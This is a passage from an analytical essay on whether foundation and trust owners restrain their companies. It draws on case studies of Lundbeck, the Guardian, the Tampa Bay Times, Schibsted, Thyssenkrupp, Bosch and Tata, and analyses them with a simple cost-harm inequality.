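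Lundbeck objected at once, but at first it did little more than write to the states asking them to stop. It argued that it could not control what happened to a drug after selling it to wholesalers. It considered withdrawing Nembutal but decided against it because some patients had no good substitute. The British human rights charity Reprieve campaigned for stronger measures, and doctors protested.

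On 1 July 2011, Lundbeck said it would control the supply of Nembutal after all. It would sell the drug only through one specialist distributor, review every order and refuse prisons in states that carried out executions by lethal injection. Buyers had to sign a statement that they would not pass the drug on without permission. Hospitals could still get the drug. Ulf Wiinberg, the chief executive, said that Lundbeck "adamantly opposes" the use of its product in capital punishment.

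This fits part of the definition of restraint, since the company changed how it sold a product and turned customers away on moral grounds. But it sacrificed very little. An execution uses a few grams of the drug, the United States carried out fewer than fifty executions a year, and Nembutal was a minor product for Lundbeck. The new distribution system cost something to run, but publicity about executions could have cost a maker of medicines much more. In H > v × s × C, the company's loss C was close to zero and may have been negative, so a parent would approve such a measure even if it placed a high value on each krone of its own.

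It is also doubtful that the foundation made the decision. The company announced the policy as its own, and the public record of the campaign is about the company's managers and their critics. The foundation could have insisted privately, or simply told managers that it would not mind the cost. But companies without such an owner have put similar controls on their drugs. Pfizer, which has ordinary investors, did so in 2016, after more than twenty other drug companies.

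Lundbeck's restrictions had a limited effect on executions because some states already had stocks, and others, including Texas, later bought pentobarbital from pharmacies that mix drugs to order. Lundbeck sold Nembutal to an American company, Akorn, at the end of 2011, and Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions. Lundbeck had earlier said that the drug's use in executions was beyond its control, but it then showed that a manufacturer can refuse one use of a drug while keeping it available to patients. A parent whose own managers make the same claim has reason to seek an independent opinion.

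The people who run such foundations often come from the industry. B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026) reports that Karsten Munk Knudsen, the departing finance chief of Novo Nordisk, will become the Lundbeck Foundation's chief executive in January 2027. He will understand a drug company's accounts better than most charity directors could, which helps the foundation stay informed. His background does less to ensure that someone at the foundation starts from the patient's point of view.

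### Cases that never became scandals

We cannot estimate from these four controversies how often foundation owners restrain drug companies. Three of them are well known because something went wrong. If a foundation quietly persuades its company to drop a dangerous drug, journalists and courts have nothing to write about. Even if foundations stopped nine harmful plans out of ten, the tenth would still produce a scandal, and someone who studied only scandals would wrongly conclude that foundations never stop harmful plans.

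The owners would add that most restraint happens before managers propose anything, through the kind of company the owners build. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, says that responsibility has "always been an integral part" of the group's purpose, and points out that Novo Nordisk was reporting on its social and environmental performance long before this became common. Even if that has kept Novo Nordisk's managers from proposing bad plans, it doesn't explain the insulin prices, because in that case the managers did propose something that would have helped patients, and the company's board rejected it.

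Selection is also a weaker explanation once a problem has become public. The Wellcome trustees had more than two years to respond to complaints about AZT, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had even longer to respond to complaints about insulin. If either had acted quietly to avoid embarrassing its managers, prices should have fallen before outsiders forced the issue or the law changed, but they did not fall early enough to show this. Foundations can apparently act in public when they think a matter is serious enough, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in its dispute with seven of the company's directors.

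Four companies are too few to support a general rule, and their cases differ. Servier's foundation may not have been told about the problem there, while Wellcome's trustees could read about theirs in the newspaper. Archived minutes from the 1980s might still show that Wellcome's trustees argued for cheaper AZT and met resistance. That would be evidence that they wanted to restrain the company, even if they gave way.

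In current cases, a parent could make its restraint easier to observe by saying in advance what it will not accept. Schultz told Kongskov that if the Carlsberg Foundation has "red lines", it is important that the brewery understands them. If a foundation also published its red lines, outsiders could check whether the company had crossed them, even in years without a scandal.

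## Have trusts that own newspapers put journalism before money?

A newspaper's parent usually has a mission to keep a particular paper independent and good, so it seldom has to stop a product, as a drug company's parent may when a lucrative medicine could hurt the people who take it. The usual conflict is over cost. Reporters are expensive, and a newspaper company can often raise its profit for a few years by dismissing some of them, or by selling itself to a chain that will. A parent restrains the company when it refuses to allow either and accepts a smaller profit or covers a loss.

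For a newspaper, H in the inequality H > v × s × C is the value of the journalism that cuts would eliminate, and C is the money they would save. Newspaper parents often own all the shares, in which case s is one and the parent bears the whole cost of forgoing the cuts. The inequality applies only if the parent has that money to lose, and many newspaper parents do not.

### The Guardian's endowment

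John Scott, the owner of the *Manchester Guardian*, put the paper into a trust in 1936. His father and brother had died within months of each other in 1932, and another round of death duties could have forced a sale. The Scott Trust (2023) describes its purpose as "securing the financial and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity" and safeguarding the paper's journalistic freedom and liberal values.

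English law limits how long a private trust can last, but this trust's purpose had no end date. In 2008 the trustees therefore moved the shares to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, and wrote the purpose and a ban on dividends into its constitution. Despite its name, the parent is now neither a trust nor a charity, so the Charity Commission does not supervise it. In 2018 the Guardian's editor, its chief executive, one of its journalists and a member of the Scott family sat on the parent's board with seven independent directors and a chair, according to the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2018).

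For decades, profits from the *Manchester Evening News* covered the losses of the *Guardian*, which belonged to the same company. In 1966 Laurence Scott, who ran the company, explored a merger with *The Times*. The *Guardian*'s editor opposed it, as did Laurence's cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trust, and the merger did not happen. This looks like real restraint by the trust, which had no endowment but could rely on the evening paper's profits.

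*Auto Trader*, a magazine of used-car advertisements that became a website, later took over the evening paper's role. The trust's operating company, Guardian Media Group, sold almost half of the business in 2007 and the rest for about £600 million in 2014. Most of the endowment came from these sales. Auto Trader was valued at more than £2 billion when it joined the stock market a year after the second sale, so the trust missed a good deal of growth by selling. However, the Guardian no longer depended on used-car advertising.

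The endowment is now worth about £1.3 billion (Prospect's *The Observer strike is about the future of liberal journalism*). A separate subsidiary manages it, so the newspaper's managers do not also run the fund that pays for their losses (Scott Trust Endowment, 2025). In the year to March 2025, Guardian Media Group took in £275.9 million and spent £24.3 million more than its operations brought in (InPublishing's *The Guardian Media Group publishes 2024/25 statutory accounts*). That shortfall was down from £36.5 million the year before and equals 1.9% of the endowment. If the fund earned 4% a year above inflation, the return the charities' managers expected in Butler-Sloss, it would bring in £52 million a year, so the trust could cover a shortfall of this size indefinitely.

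Some of that money is meant to earn a return. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike*, Ole Jacob Sunde, the trust's chair, wrote that much of the spending "reflects deliberate investment in editorial capabilities and technology". The investment seems to be paying off in America. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports record US revenue of $81 million in the year to March 2026, about 70% of it from readers' online donations. The Guardian's chief executive credited the paper's ownership and its free website, among other things. Readers evidently give partly because no shareholder will pocket the money, so some of the trust's principles bring in revenue.

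The trust's generosity has limits. In 2016, after losses and weak markets had reduced the fund by about £100 million in eighteen months, Guardian Media Group announced that it would cut costs by a fifth and shed 250 jobs. But the trust's directors have an easier choice than the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. They have no medical research to fund and no applicants to turn down, so spending more on the Guardian's journalism today only leaves less for its journalism later.

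### The Observer

Guardian Media Group bought the *Observer*, the world's oldest Sunday newspaper, in 1993. In 2024 it proposed to transfer the paper to Tortoise Media, a start-up led by James Harding, a former editor of *The Times*. Tortoise was losing money, and many staff thought it wrong to gamble the paper's future on it. Prospect described the deal as "essentially gifting" the paper. The Guardian and Observer branch of the National Union of Journalists reported that 93% of its members backed a strike. About 500 people (Ponsford, 2024, *Guardian strike*) walked out for 48 hours in early December, in the company's first strike since 1971.

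The trust offered new assurances for the Observer and its 70 staff just before the strike, and approved the sale in principle as the strike ended. The deal included £25 million of new investment and a commitment to keep printing on Sundays (Jones and Saker-Clark, 2024, *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed*). Tortoise promised to honour the main employment terms of staff who stayed (ABC News, *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*). The trust also bought a stake of about 9% in Tortoise, with a seat on both its editorial and its commercial board. Tortoise took ownership of the paper in April 2025.

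*Sale of the Observer to Tortoise Media agreed in principle* (The Guardian, 2024) reports that the trust publicly argued the new owner would "protect the Observer's future" and build it a digital service. This is plausible, because the Observer had no website of its own and came second in a group devoted to the Guardian, whereas it would be Tortoise's main title. Sunde told staff that the deal met the criteria he had set out earlier that week (Phillips, 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*).

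Lack of money cannot explain the decision, because the trust could have invested £25 million in the Observer itself using less than 2% of its endowment. The trust's purpose helps to explain it. The directors have to secure the independence of the Guardian, and the purpose does not mention the Observer, so a director who wanted to spend the endowment on the Observer would have had to argue that the Guardian would benefit. The union did argue something like this, calling the sale "a serious blow to the Guardian" because it left more of the British news agenda to right-wing papers. The board disagreed, and the Guardian's editor, Katharine Viner, who sits on it, publicly supported the sale.

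The trust therefore seems to have put one newspaper before another, which is different from putting money before journalism. But the dispute also shows that people outside the board can do little to change its decisions. Most of the paper's journalists thought the trust was failing its values, and a strike won them better terms but did not stop the deal.

### A school that lived on a newspaper

Nelson Poynter, who owned Florida's *St. Petersburg Times* (now the *Tampa Bay Times*), did not want his descendants to inherit it. "I've never met my great-grandchildren and I might not like them," he said, according to *Somewhere East of Eden*, a 2008 essay in the Columbia Journalism Review. He had planned to leave the paper to a foundation until the 1969 tax law prevented it. Schools were exempt, so he founded one for working journalists, now called the Poynter Institute, and left it most of his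 shares when he died in 1978.

He also gave one person the right to vote the shares and name a successor. In 2008 that person was Paul Tash, who edited the paper, ran the company and chaired the school. The parent had full power over the company and full knowledge of it only in the sense that the same man was in charge of both.

In good years the arrangement worked well. Tash aimed for a profit margin above 10%, about half of what most newspaper companies demanded. In 2006 the company still paid the school $6.2 million in dividends, about two-thirds of its funding. The school grew from four employees at its start to more than sixty by 2007.

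The school could have had an endowment instead of a newspaper company. In the late 1980s the Texas investor Robert Bass joined with the founder's nieces, who owned a minority stake, and offered $270 million for the whole company. He argued that the money would support the school better than the paper's profits did, which fits the usual advice that a charity should spread its investments. At a 5% return, $270 million would have produced $13.5 million a year, though other shareholders would have taken part of the money. The company's managers refused, Bass sued, and the two sides settled. The refusal kept the paper independent, but the school still relied on a single newspaper when the internet took away much of the advertising soon afterward.

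The company stopped paying dividends in 2011. Over the next four years the school ran deficits totaling $11.3 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Poynter Institute For Media Studies Inc*. It cut its yearly spending from $8.2 million in 2011 to $5.3 million in 2016. In 2015 it sold land and an office building (Poynter (2017)). That year it also lent the newspaper company about $6 million to help it buy and close a competitor, the *Tampa Tribune*. The company paid neither interest nor principal on the loan in 2017, and in 2018 the school wrote off $1 million of it in exchange for the paper's fact-checking service, PolitiFact (Poynter (2018)).

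The school's property also became security for the newspaper's debts. To pay off an expensive $18 million loan in 2017, the company borrowed $12 million from eight local investors and arranged up to $20 million more from a Chicago lender, which took the school's assets as collateral, according to Poynter (2017). Four of the investors stayed anonymous, which was odd because the newspaper might have to report on them. Tash, by then both chair of the parent and chief executive of the company, was one of the four named investors, so he was also the company's creditor.

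In 2021 the company closed its printing plant, cutting about 150 jobs, and repaid the local investors by selling the plant for $21 million (St. Pete Catalyst's *Tampa Bay Times sells St. Pete printing plant in $21M deal*). Later that year the federal pension insurer took over the paper's pension plan, which was about $100 million short. Edmonds (2021) notes that the insurer also held claims on the school's property.

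Depending on a company for money can make a parent less willing to restrain it, but in Florida the dependence hurt the parent instead. When the company got into trouble, the parent did not have the means to rescue it and became poorer by trying.

The school did put journalism before money for a time. CJR's *What will happen to the Tampa Bay Times?* (2015) reports that giving up the dividend let the paper make smaller cuts at first than much of the industry. The paper won several Pulitzer Prizes as its finances collapsed. But one man made the decisions for both the school and the paper, so nobody at the school was responsible for questioning whether giving up the dividend was worth it. A former staff member told CJR that the chief executive of a public company would be gone after a second year without profit. Tash conceded that the system "does not achieve that result so easily" but argued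 that it provided continuity.

The newsroom still shrank, from 406 people in 2006 to about half that by early 2015. The paper now prints two days a week instead of seven, and in August 2024 it announced it would eliminate 60 jobs, a fifth of its staff (Poynter, 2024). In November 2026 its top two executives announced they would leave at the end of the year, according to Editor and Publisher's *Top business leaders at Poynter's Tampa Bay Times to depart* (2026). *Tampa Bay Times lays off six journalists covering sports, education, politics* (Roa, 2026) reports another round of editorial layoffs on 1 December.

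The school has recovered by finding other supporters. It had revenue of $17.4 million in 2024, about 60% of it from contributions, but ran a deficit of $1.7 million. It no longer subsidises the paper or takes money from it, but their leadership still overlaps. Neil Brown, a former editor of the Times, is president and chairman of the school and is about to chair the newspaper's board as well.

### The Norwegian trust that bought its papers

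The Tinius Trust had much less control over its company, the Norwegian media group Schibsted, than the other two parents had over theirs. Tinius Nagell-Erichsen, a descendant of Schibsted's founder, set up the trust in 1996, after the family company had gone public. The trust's purpose is to keep Schibsted independent, with free newsrooms, credible journalism and healthy long-term finances. Schibsted published *VG* and *Aftenposten* in Norway and *Aftonbladet* and *Svenska Dagbladet* in Sweden.

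The trust owned only about a quarter of Schibsted, but the company's articles of association required a three-quarters majority for the most important decisions and barred anyone from holding more than 30% of the shares. With slightly more than 25% of the votes, the trust could block any change to those rules, though it could not order the company to do anything. Its stake worked mainly as a deterrent, because bidders for the newspapers knew that the trust could refuse. In 2015 Schibsted created a second class of shares, each with a tenth of the votes of an existing share, which let it raise money for acquisitions without diluting the trust's blocking power.

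It needed the money for online marketplaces, where people sell cars, homes and second-hand goods. These had grown out of the newspapers' classified advertisements, and they became worth far more than the papers. The trust did not restrain the marketplaces, and had no obvious reason to. But investors who wanted a pure marketplace business increasingly saw the newspapers as a burden. If those investors could have outvoted the trust, they might have sold the papers to the highest bidder.

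The trust bought the newspapers from Schibsted for about 6.3 billion Norwegian kroner, in a sale announced in December 2023 and completed in June 2024. The marketplaces stayed in a separate listed company, with the trust as its largest shareholder. Because the trust was both the buyer and the seller's main owner, other shareholders had good reason to examine the price.

If the price was fair, the trust lost no money in the purchase itself. Its sacrifice was to own newspapers outright when it could have kept the money in a faster-growing business. It also took on a risk, because the marketplaces' profits no longer support the newsrooms from within the same company. If subscriptions fall short, the trust has to make cuts or find the money itself. The papers haven't been separate from the marketplaces long enough to show which it would choose.

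### Wealth or wording?

| Parent | What it aims to protect | Wealth outside the newspapers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Trust | The independence of the Guardian | About £1.3 billion | Covers the Guardian's losses; gave up the Observer |
| Poynter Institute | Journalism teaching, and local ownership of the Times | A building, some land and a few million dollars in securities | Kept the Times, which shrank severely |
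| Tinius Trust | Independent newsrooms at Schibsted | A large stake in online marketplaces | Bought the newspapers |

The Guardian is expanding in America while the Tampa Bay Times prints twice a week. The owners' wealth outside the papers explains this difference much better than the founders' wording does, because all three founders wanted independent journalism to outlive them and tried to make that binding. The Scott Trust could cover a bad year from its investments, and the Tinius Trust could outlast impatient shareholders, but the Poynter Institute had to mortgage its own property.

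But the wording of a parent's founding documents helps determine what it chooses to protect, though money seems to determine how much it can protect. The Scott Trust could afford to keep both of its papers but kept only the one named in its purpose. The Poynter Institute could not afford to protect the newsroom, but it kept the local ownership that its founder cared about.

Three cases cannot settle this question, especially because their markets were so different. The Guardian, unlike a paper in Florida, can ask readers all over the world for money. American regional papers declined under every kind of owner, including the private equity firm that owned the Tampa Tribune. An endowment would also have had to be very large to save the Times. Covering a loss of $10 million every year from a fund that earns 4% above inflation takes $250 million. That is nearly what Bass offered for the whole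 company, but the school would have had to sell the newspaper to get his money.

The other two trusts avoided this problem because their groups also owned something valuable that was not part of the mission. Used-car advertising was not part of the Scott Trust's mission, so the trust could run Auto Trader for profit and then sell it. The Florida company had a smaller business of this kind, the political publisher Congressional Quarterly, and sold it in 2009, but by the end of 2016 the school held only $2.8 million in securities. A parent that relies for money on its only company, the one it may have to restrain, has nothing comparable to sell except its shares in that company.

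## What have foundation owners of manufacturers done when mission and money conflicted?

A charity that needs its company's dividends might restrain the company more readily if people with no claim on the profits held the voting rights. Bosch, a German engineering company, has separated votes from profits in this way since 1964. The charities that own shares in Thyssenkrupp, a German steel and engineering group, and Tata, India's largest business group, vote those shares themselves, so their decisions show what happens without that separation.

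| Company | Charity's share of the capital | Charity's share of the votes | Other large voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyssenkrupp | 20.93% | 20.93% | BlackRock, more than 5% |
| Bosch | About 94% | None | The Industrietreuhand, about 93%; the Bosch family, about 7% |
| Tata Sons | About 66% | About 66%, plus a disputed veto on the board | The Shapoorji Pallonji Group, about 18% |

At manufacturers, mission and money often conflict over whether to close factories or break up the group. At Bosch, they also conflicted over software that helped cars pollute.

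### The Krupp foundation's shrinking stake

Alfried Krupp, the last sole owner of the family's steel company, died in 1967 and left his whole fortune to a charitable foundation. The foundation started work in 1968 with all the company's shares, according to the Krupp Foundation's *Jahresprogramm 2026*. Under its charter, the foundation is to support causes such as science, education and health, but also to preserve the unity of the company as far as possible. Since Krupp merged with its rival Thyssen in 1999, the foundation has been the largest shareholder in the much bigger combined group. The Krupp Foundation's *Annual programme 2025* puts its stake at 20.93%, and each share carries one vote.

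A large German company has a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. According to thyssenkrupp's *Right of designation*, the foundation may name one member of this board if it owns at least 10% of the shares, two at 15% and three at 25%. Ursula Gather, who chairs the foundation, holds one of the foundation's two seats.

The foundation used to have three. In December 2013, after heavy losses on steelworks in Brazil and Alabama, Thyssenkrupp sold €882 million of new shares. Fastmarkets' *Krupp Foundation’s power weakens after ThyssenKrupp share sale* reports that the foundation's stake fell from 25.3% to about 23%. The foundation could then no longer be sure of blocking mergers and other decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Keeping its share would have cost about €223 million when Thyssenkrupp was paying no dividend. Another share issue in 2017 reduced the stake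 to its present level.

A parent that depends on one company can therefore lose its power over that company just when the company is in trouble. The foundation owns about 130 million Thyssenkrupp shares, so the 2017/18 dividend of 15 cents a share brought it roughly €20 million. Thyssenkrupp then paid no dividend for three years, and the foundation had to cut its grants.

### Breaking up a company it was meant to preserve

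In 2018 Cevian, a Swedish fund with about 18% of Thyssenkrupp's shares, and Elliott, an American hedge fund with a smaller stake, were pressing the company to break itself up. Heinrich Hiesinger, the chief executive, resigned in July, days after agreeing to combine the European steel business with Tata's. The chair of the supervisory board left later that month. Both men said they had lost the trust of large shareholders, and critics blamed Ursula Gather, who chaired the Krupp foundation, the company's largest shareholder, for not defending them.

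In September the new chief executive proposed splitting the group into two listed companies. He dropped the plan in May 2019, when he also abandoned the Tata venture because he expected European regulators to block it. The Krupp Foundation's *Statement zu der Ad-Hoc-Mitteilung der thyssenkrupp AG vom 10. Mai 2019* (2019) confirms that the foundation had supported both plans. The foundation added that it wanted competitive businesses, secure jobs and a company that could keep paying dividends.

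In 2020, Thyssenkrupp sold its elevator business, the most profitable part of the group, for €17.2 billion to a consortium led by the private equity firms Advent and Cinven. The foundation did not publicly oppose the sale. The foundation's share of the price, roughly a fifth, would have been about €3.6 billion, or some 180 years of dividends at the 2017/18 rate. But Thyssenkrupp needed the money for its debts, pensions and losses, and the foundation's dividends did not resume until 2023.

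Selling the elevators broke up the group, but refusing might have ruined what was left of it, and the charter asks for unity only "as far as possible", so it is hard to call the sale putting money before the mission. A foundation that cared only about grants might also have voted for the sale, because a bankrupt company pays no dividends, so the outcome doesn't show whether mission or money mattered more.

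The steel business has been a harder test, because many people in the Ruhr region associate Krupp with steel jobs. In November 2024 Thyssenkrupp announced that it would cut or outsource 11,000 of the division's 27,000 jobs. The foundation did not stop the plan. In October 2026 it approved in principle a spin-off of the whole division (Haas, 2026, *Thyssenkrupp’s largest shareholder nods to Steel spin-off*). *Krupp-Stiftung* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Gather thought it was a good time to make the steel business independent.

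The foundation can often block a spin-off alone, even with only a 21% stake. A German spin-off needs approval from three-quarters of the capital represented at the shareholders' meeting, so 21% is enough to block one if less than about 84% of the shares are represented, as is common at large companies. This gives the foundation enough power to insist on better terms for steelworkers, or to keep the steel business in the group.

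Gather denies that she is after dividends. "We are by no means a greedy foundation," she told Meinke and Tyrock (2026), in *Krupp-Stiftungschefin Ursula Gather*. She may well be right, since a loss-making steel business could drag down the other divisions and their jobs. Politicians have also had a voice in the foundation. *State leader named to board of main ThyssenKrupp shareholder* reports that in 2017 Armin Laschet, who then led the government of the state where most of the steelworks are, was elected to the foundation's board, though the foundation said he would serve as an individual. Even so, it has accepted every major proposal to split up Thyssenkrupp since 2018, and there is no clear case in which it made the company give up money for the mission.

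### Why Bosch's foundation has no votes

Robert Bosch, who died in 1942, described three possible ownership structures in his will, and his executors chose one that separates votes from dividends, according to stewards.gr, a site that promotes this kind of ownership. In 1964 a charitable company, now called the Robert Bosch Stiftung, acquired most of the family's shares. The votes went to a separate body, now called the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand.

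The Stiftung's money comes from Bosch's dividends. The Industrietreuhand, a partnership of about ten people, elects the shareholders' representatives on Bosch's supervisory board. Its partners are present and former Bosch leaders and people from outside business, and they choose their own successors. The Stiftung's own board of trustees oversees its managers but has no say in running Bosch. In 2020 the family gave away almost all its remaining shares but kept 0.001% of the capital with about 7% of the votes, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

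The executors' main aim was to keep the company independent. If the charity had held the votes, it might have pressed for higher dividends to pay for its grants, leaving Bosch less to invest. Under the split, Bosch can keep most of its profit, and the charity can't vote against it.

The split also protects the company from moral objections by the charity. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes a 1972 remark by Hans Merkle, then Bosch's chief executive, that the arrangement let the charity serve the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices". Restraining a company consists largely of questioning those practices, so the charity had given up that task. Bosch defines the Industrietreuhand's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence, and in particular its financial independence.

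### Bosch and the diesel affair

Bosch made the engine computers that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. The software could recognise a test and reduce pollution only during the test, so on the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. After the scandal broke in 2015, German newspapers reported that Bosch had warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using such functions in ordinary driving would be illegal, but Bosch kept supplying the computers.

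German prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Bosch had delivered about 17 million engine computers since 2008, some of them with illegal software, to carmakers in Germany and abroad. They fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision, of which €2 million was a penalty and the rest was set to recover what Bosch had gained. Bosch had already agreed to pay $327.5 million to American car owners, without admitting liability.

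Nothing in the public record suggests that the Industrietreuhand tried to stop the deliveries before the scandal, or that it investigated them. It could have replaced the directors who oversaw Bosch's managers, and it had almost no financial stake in the sales, so it was well placed to restrain the company if an interest in profit is the main obstacle to restraint.

The Industrietreuhand may not have known about the illegal functions, since a few lines of code in one component are easy to miss in a company as large as Bosch. But it was better placed to find out than most parents. Franz Fehrenbach, who led it from 2012, had been Bosch's chief executive since 2003 and also chaired the supervisory board. Nothing public shows that he knew about the functions. As his career illustrates, the Industrietreuhand gets its expertise by recruiting people who used to run the company. If they had heard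 of the problem, they would have been judging decisions made under their own leadership.

Enforcement was weak too. The Industrietreuhand is an ordinary partnership, so no charity regulator checks how it votes, and the charity that owns the shares has given up its voting rights. American regulators and German prosecutors exposed and punished the cheating.

### Bosch's job cuts

From 2024 Bosch announced a series of job cuts, mostly in car parts, as carmakers ordered less and electric cars sold more slowly than it had expected. In September 2025 it announced 13,000 more cuts, bringing the total to about 22,000, mostly in Germany. Employees protested, and their union accused Bosch of abandoning its traditions. On his 80th birthday Robert Bosch had asked his successors to carry on as he had, for the good of both the company and "each and every associate" (as translated on stewards.gr).

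No outside investor forced Bosch to make these cuts. The people with 93% of the votes would receive almost none of the dividends that might have led a family or a hedge fund to want the cuts. Their mission of protecting the company's financial independence is enough to explain why they went along, because they would see low profits as a threat to that independence, whoever owned the shares. Bosch can't raise money on the stock market without bringing in new owners, so it has to pay for factories and research mainly from its earnings or by borrowing. In 2024 its operating margin was 3.5%, half its target of 7%.

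Bosch shows that removing the financial stake does not remove the pressure for profit. The cuts may have saved other jobs. The founder cared about both his workers and his company, and nobody could keep every promise to both in a shrinking market.

### The veto at Tata

India's Tata trusts together own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company for a group that makes steel, cars and software. This stake gives them both votes and money. *The Tata Sons vs Cyrus Mistry*, by Bhatt & Joshi Associates, reports that the largest trust, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, owns 27.97% and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust owns 23.56%. The trusts fund causes including health care, education and rural development.

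The trusts also have special rights under the company's articles of association, which shareholders adopted in 2000 and amended in 2014, according to Bhatt & Joshi Associates. As long as the two main trusts together hold at least 40% of the shares, they can nominate a third of the directors. Article 121 also requires board decisions to have the support of a majority of the trusts' nominees. In principle, this power is close to ideal for a parent, since the nominees can block a plan without dismissing anyone.

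The trusts used their power most dramatically in October 2016, when the board removed Cyrus Mistry as chairman. His family controls the Shapoorji Pallonji Group, the largest outside shareholder. Mistry said that the group had kept making the Nano, an unprofitable small car, for emotional reasons and faced huge write-downs on earlier investments. If the trusts removed him for wanting to close such businesses, they might have been protecting jobs or the founders' legacy at the expense of profit.

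But Tata Sons also gave commercial reasons. It complained that dividends from its companies other than Tata Consultancy Services, its profitable software business, had fallen from 10 billion rupees in 2012/13 to 7.8 billion in 2015/16. Personal distrust between Mistry and Ratan Tata, who chaired the trusts and had run the group before Mistry, also played a part. The removal proves that the trusts had power but, like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's dismissal of seven directors, doesn't show that they used it to restrain the business.

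Mistry's family sued. An appeal tribunal ordered his reinstatement, but the Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons in March 2021. BloombergQuint's *Billionaire Mistry Family Loses Court Battle in Tata Feud* reports that the court found his removal legal and rejected his allegations of mismanagement. The court also upheld the trusts' special voting rights. Tata's main lawyer, Harish Salve, called the ruling an important precedent on such rights, according to BloombergQuint's *Tata-Mistry Case*.

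The court's most important holding for a charity that wants to restrain its company was that directors nominated by a charitable trust owe a duty to the trust's beneficiaries as well as to the company. If they owed a duty only to the company, they might break the law by blocking a profitable product for the charity's sake. Unni (2021), in *Supreme Court’s Mistry-Tata Judgment*, argued that the court should reconsider because directors must put the company's interests "above anything else". Ramachandran and Ramesh (2022), in *Tata Vs Mistry*, also wanted the court to revisit its view of what a board is for. Asia Times reported that the court refused to review the judgment.

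### The trustees fall out

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel succeeded him at the trusts. Within a year the trustees were quarrelling over who should represent them on the board of Tata Sons. In September 2025 a majority refused to reappoint one nominee, Vijay Singh, who then left the board. The next month the trusts declined to renew the term of Mehli Mistry, one of the trustees who had opposed Singh.

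The quarrel worsened when the trustees disagreed about whether Tata Sons should list on the stock market. In 2022 India's central bank had classified it as one of the largest finance companies, which must list within three years. The Hitavada's *Boardroom battle Tata Sons reappoints Chandrasekaran, but Trusts call resolution ‘illegal’* (2026) reports that Tata Sons repaid more than 210 billion rupees of debt and asked to be taken off the register, but that the bank refused on 11 September 2026. Both main trusts had resolved unanimously in July 2025 that the company should stay private.

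Six days after the refusal, the board of Tata Sons voted four to one to reappoint its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, for five years. Noel Tata, one of the trusts' two nominees on the board, cast the vote against. The trusts declared the resolution void because it needed the support of a majority of their nominees, which meant both. The other nominee, Venu Srinivasan, had also refused an instruction from the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust to vote against a listing, saying that he had an independent duty as a director.

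Four trustees, including Noel, accused Srinivasan and Singh of breaching their duties by publicly supporting a listing without first asking the trustees to reconsider, according to Prokerala's *Tata Trusts trustees accuse Venu Srinivasan and Vijay Singh* (2026). The two men in turn accused Darius Khambata, who had signed the letter, of trying to consolidate control, as Free Press Journal's *Tata Trusts Rift Deepens* reports. Although the trusts had nominees on the board, Noel complained that the trusts had not been told what the company was planning, according to Kochuveedan's *Noel blasts Chandrasekaran for keeping Trusts in the dark on listing* (2026).

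On 28 September, the trusts proposed merging two operating companies into Tata Sons so that the listing rule would no longer apply, VCCircle's *Tata Trusts proposes Tata Sons revamp to prevent listing driven by RBI* (2026) reports. The board rejected the proposal on 30 November because it would limit Tata Sons' ability to finance the group. It approved a listing plan instead, with Chandrasekaran using a casting vote, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026).

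Two of the trusts had sued the company and six of its directors four days earlier, asking the Bombay High Court to stop the chairman from using a casting vote when their nominees were split. *Bombay HC allows Nov 30 Tata Sons board meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the court refused to intervene before the meeting but said its final orders would govern the outcome. The next hearing is in January 2027. According to *Tata Trusts Readies For Court Fight* (Mookerji, 2026), the trusts point out that Tata Sons itself defended the nominees' voting rights against Mistry, which is a good argument. Shareholders must also ratify Chandrasekaran's appointment, so the trusts could still defeat it if they vote together.

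It isn't clear that the trusts are showing restraint by opposing a listing of Tata Sons. A listing would let them sell shares easily, and The Hitavada cites an estimate of $230 billion for the company, which would make their stake worth about $150 billion. They seem willing to forgo easy sales for the sake of independence, but they would still own the same businesses, so they may not lose anything by staying private. A listing would also bring in outside shareholders and stricter rules, and might weaken the trusts' special rights. Opposing it therefore protects the trustees' own position, as refusing a takeover does, and nobody has suggested that a listed Tata Sons would do more harm to the public.

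Still, the dispute reveals a weakness that would matter just as much if the trusts were trying to stop a dangerous product. Their contractual veto works through individuals, one of whom changed sides. The board has overruled the trusts' chairman twice in three months, although the trusts have two-thirds of the votes and a favourable Supreme Court judgment.

### Votes without money

Separating votes from money at Bosch solved one problem, the voting shareholder's dependence on dividends. The Krupp foundation had reason to worry about its next dividend whenever Thyssenkrupp proposed to sell something. Bosch's Industrietreuhand has no grants to fund, so it can let the company invest for decades without worrying about the charity's income in the meantime.

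In the inequality H > v × s × C, s is zero for a body with no economic stake, so it should stop any product that does harm, provided it cares about that harm. The Industrietreuhand's purpose is the company's survival and independence, so it has to count the company's lost profit as a loss to its mission, even though the money belongs to others. Harm to outsiders matters to that purpose mainly when it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company.

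Suppose a component would earn Bosch €400 million, after any expected fines, and do €1 billion of damage to people's health. Voters loyal only to the company would let it go ahead, although they own almost none of the shares. A charity with 94% of the shares would lose €376 million by stopping it, but would still do so if it had the votes and valued each euro of health damage as highly as a euro of its own grants (v = 1). In this example, the split between shares and votes removes a restraint on the company.

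Real charities are less reliable than the one in the example. The Krupp and Tata charities kept their votes, but neither has clearly used them to prevent harm to outsiders at the company's expense. Giving the Robert Bosch Stiftung its votes back might only have led it to demand dividends from Bosch. But the Stiftung funds work on health and other public causes, so its trustees would at least have had a reason to ask how the diesel software was affecting people's lungs.

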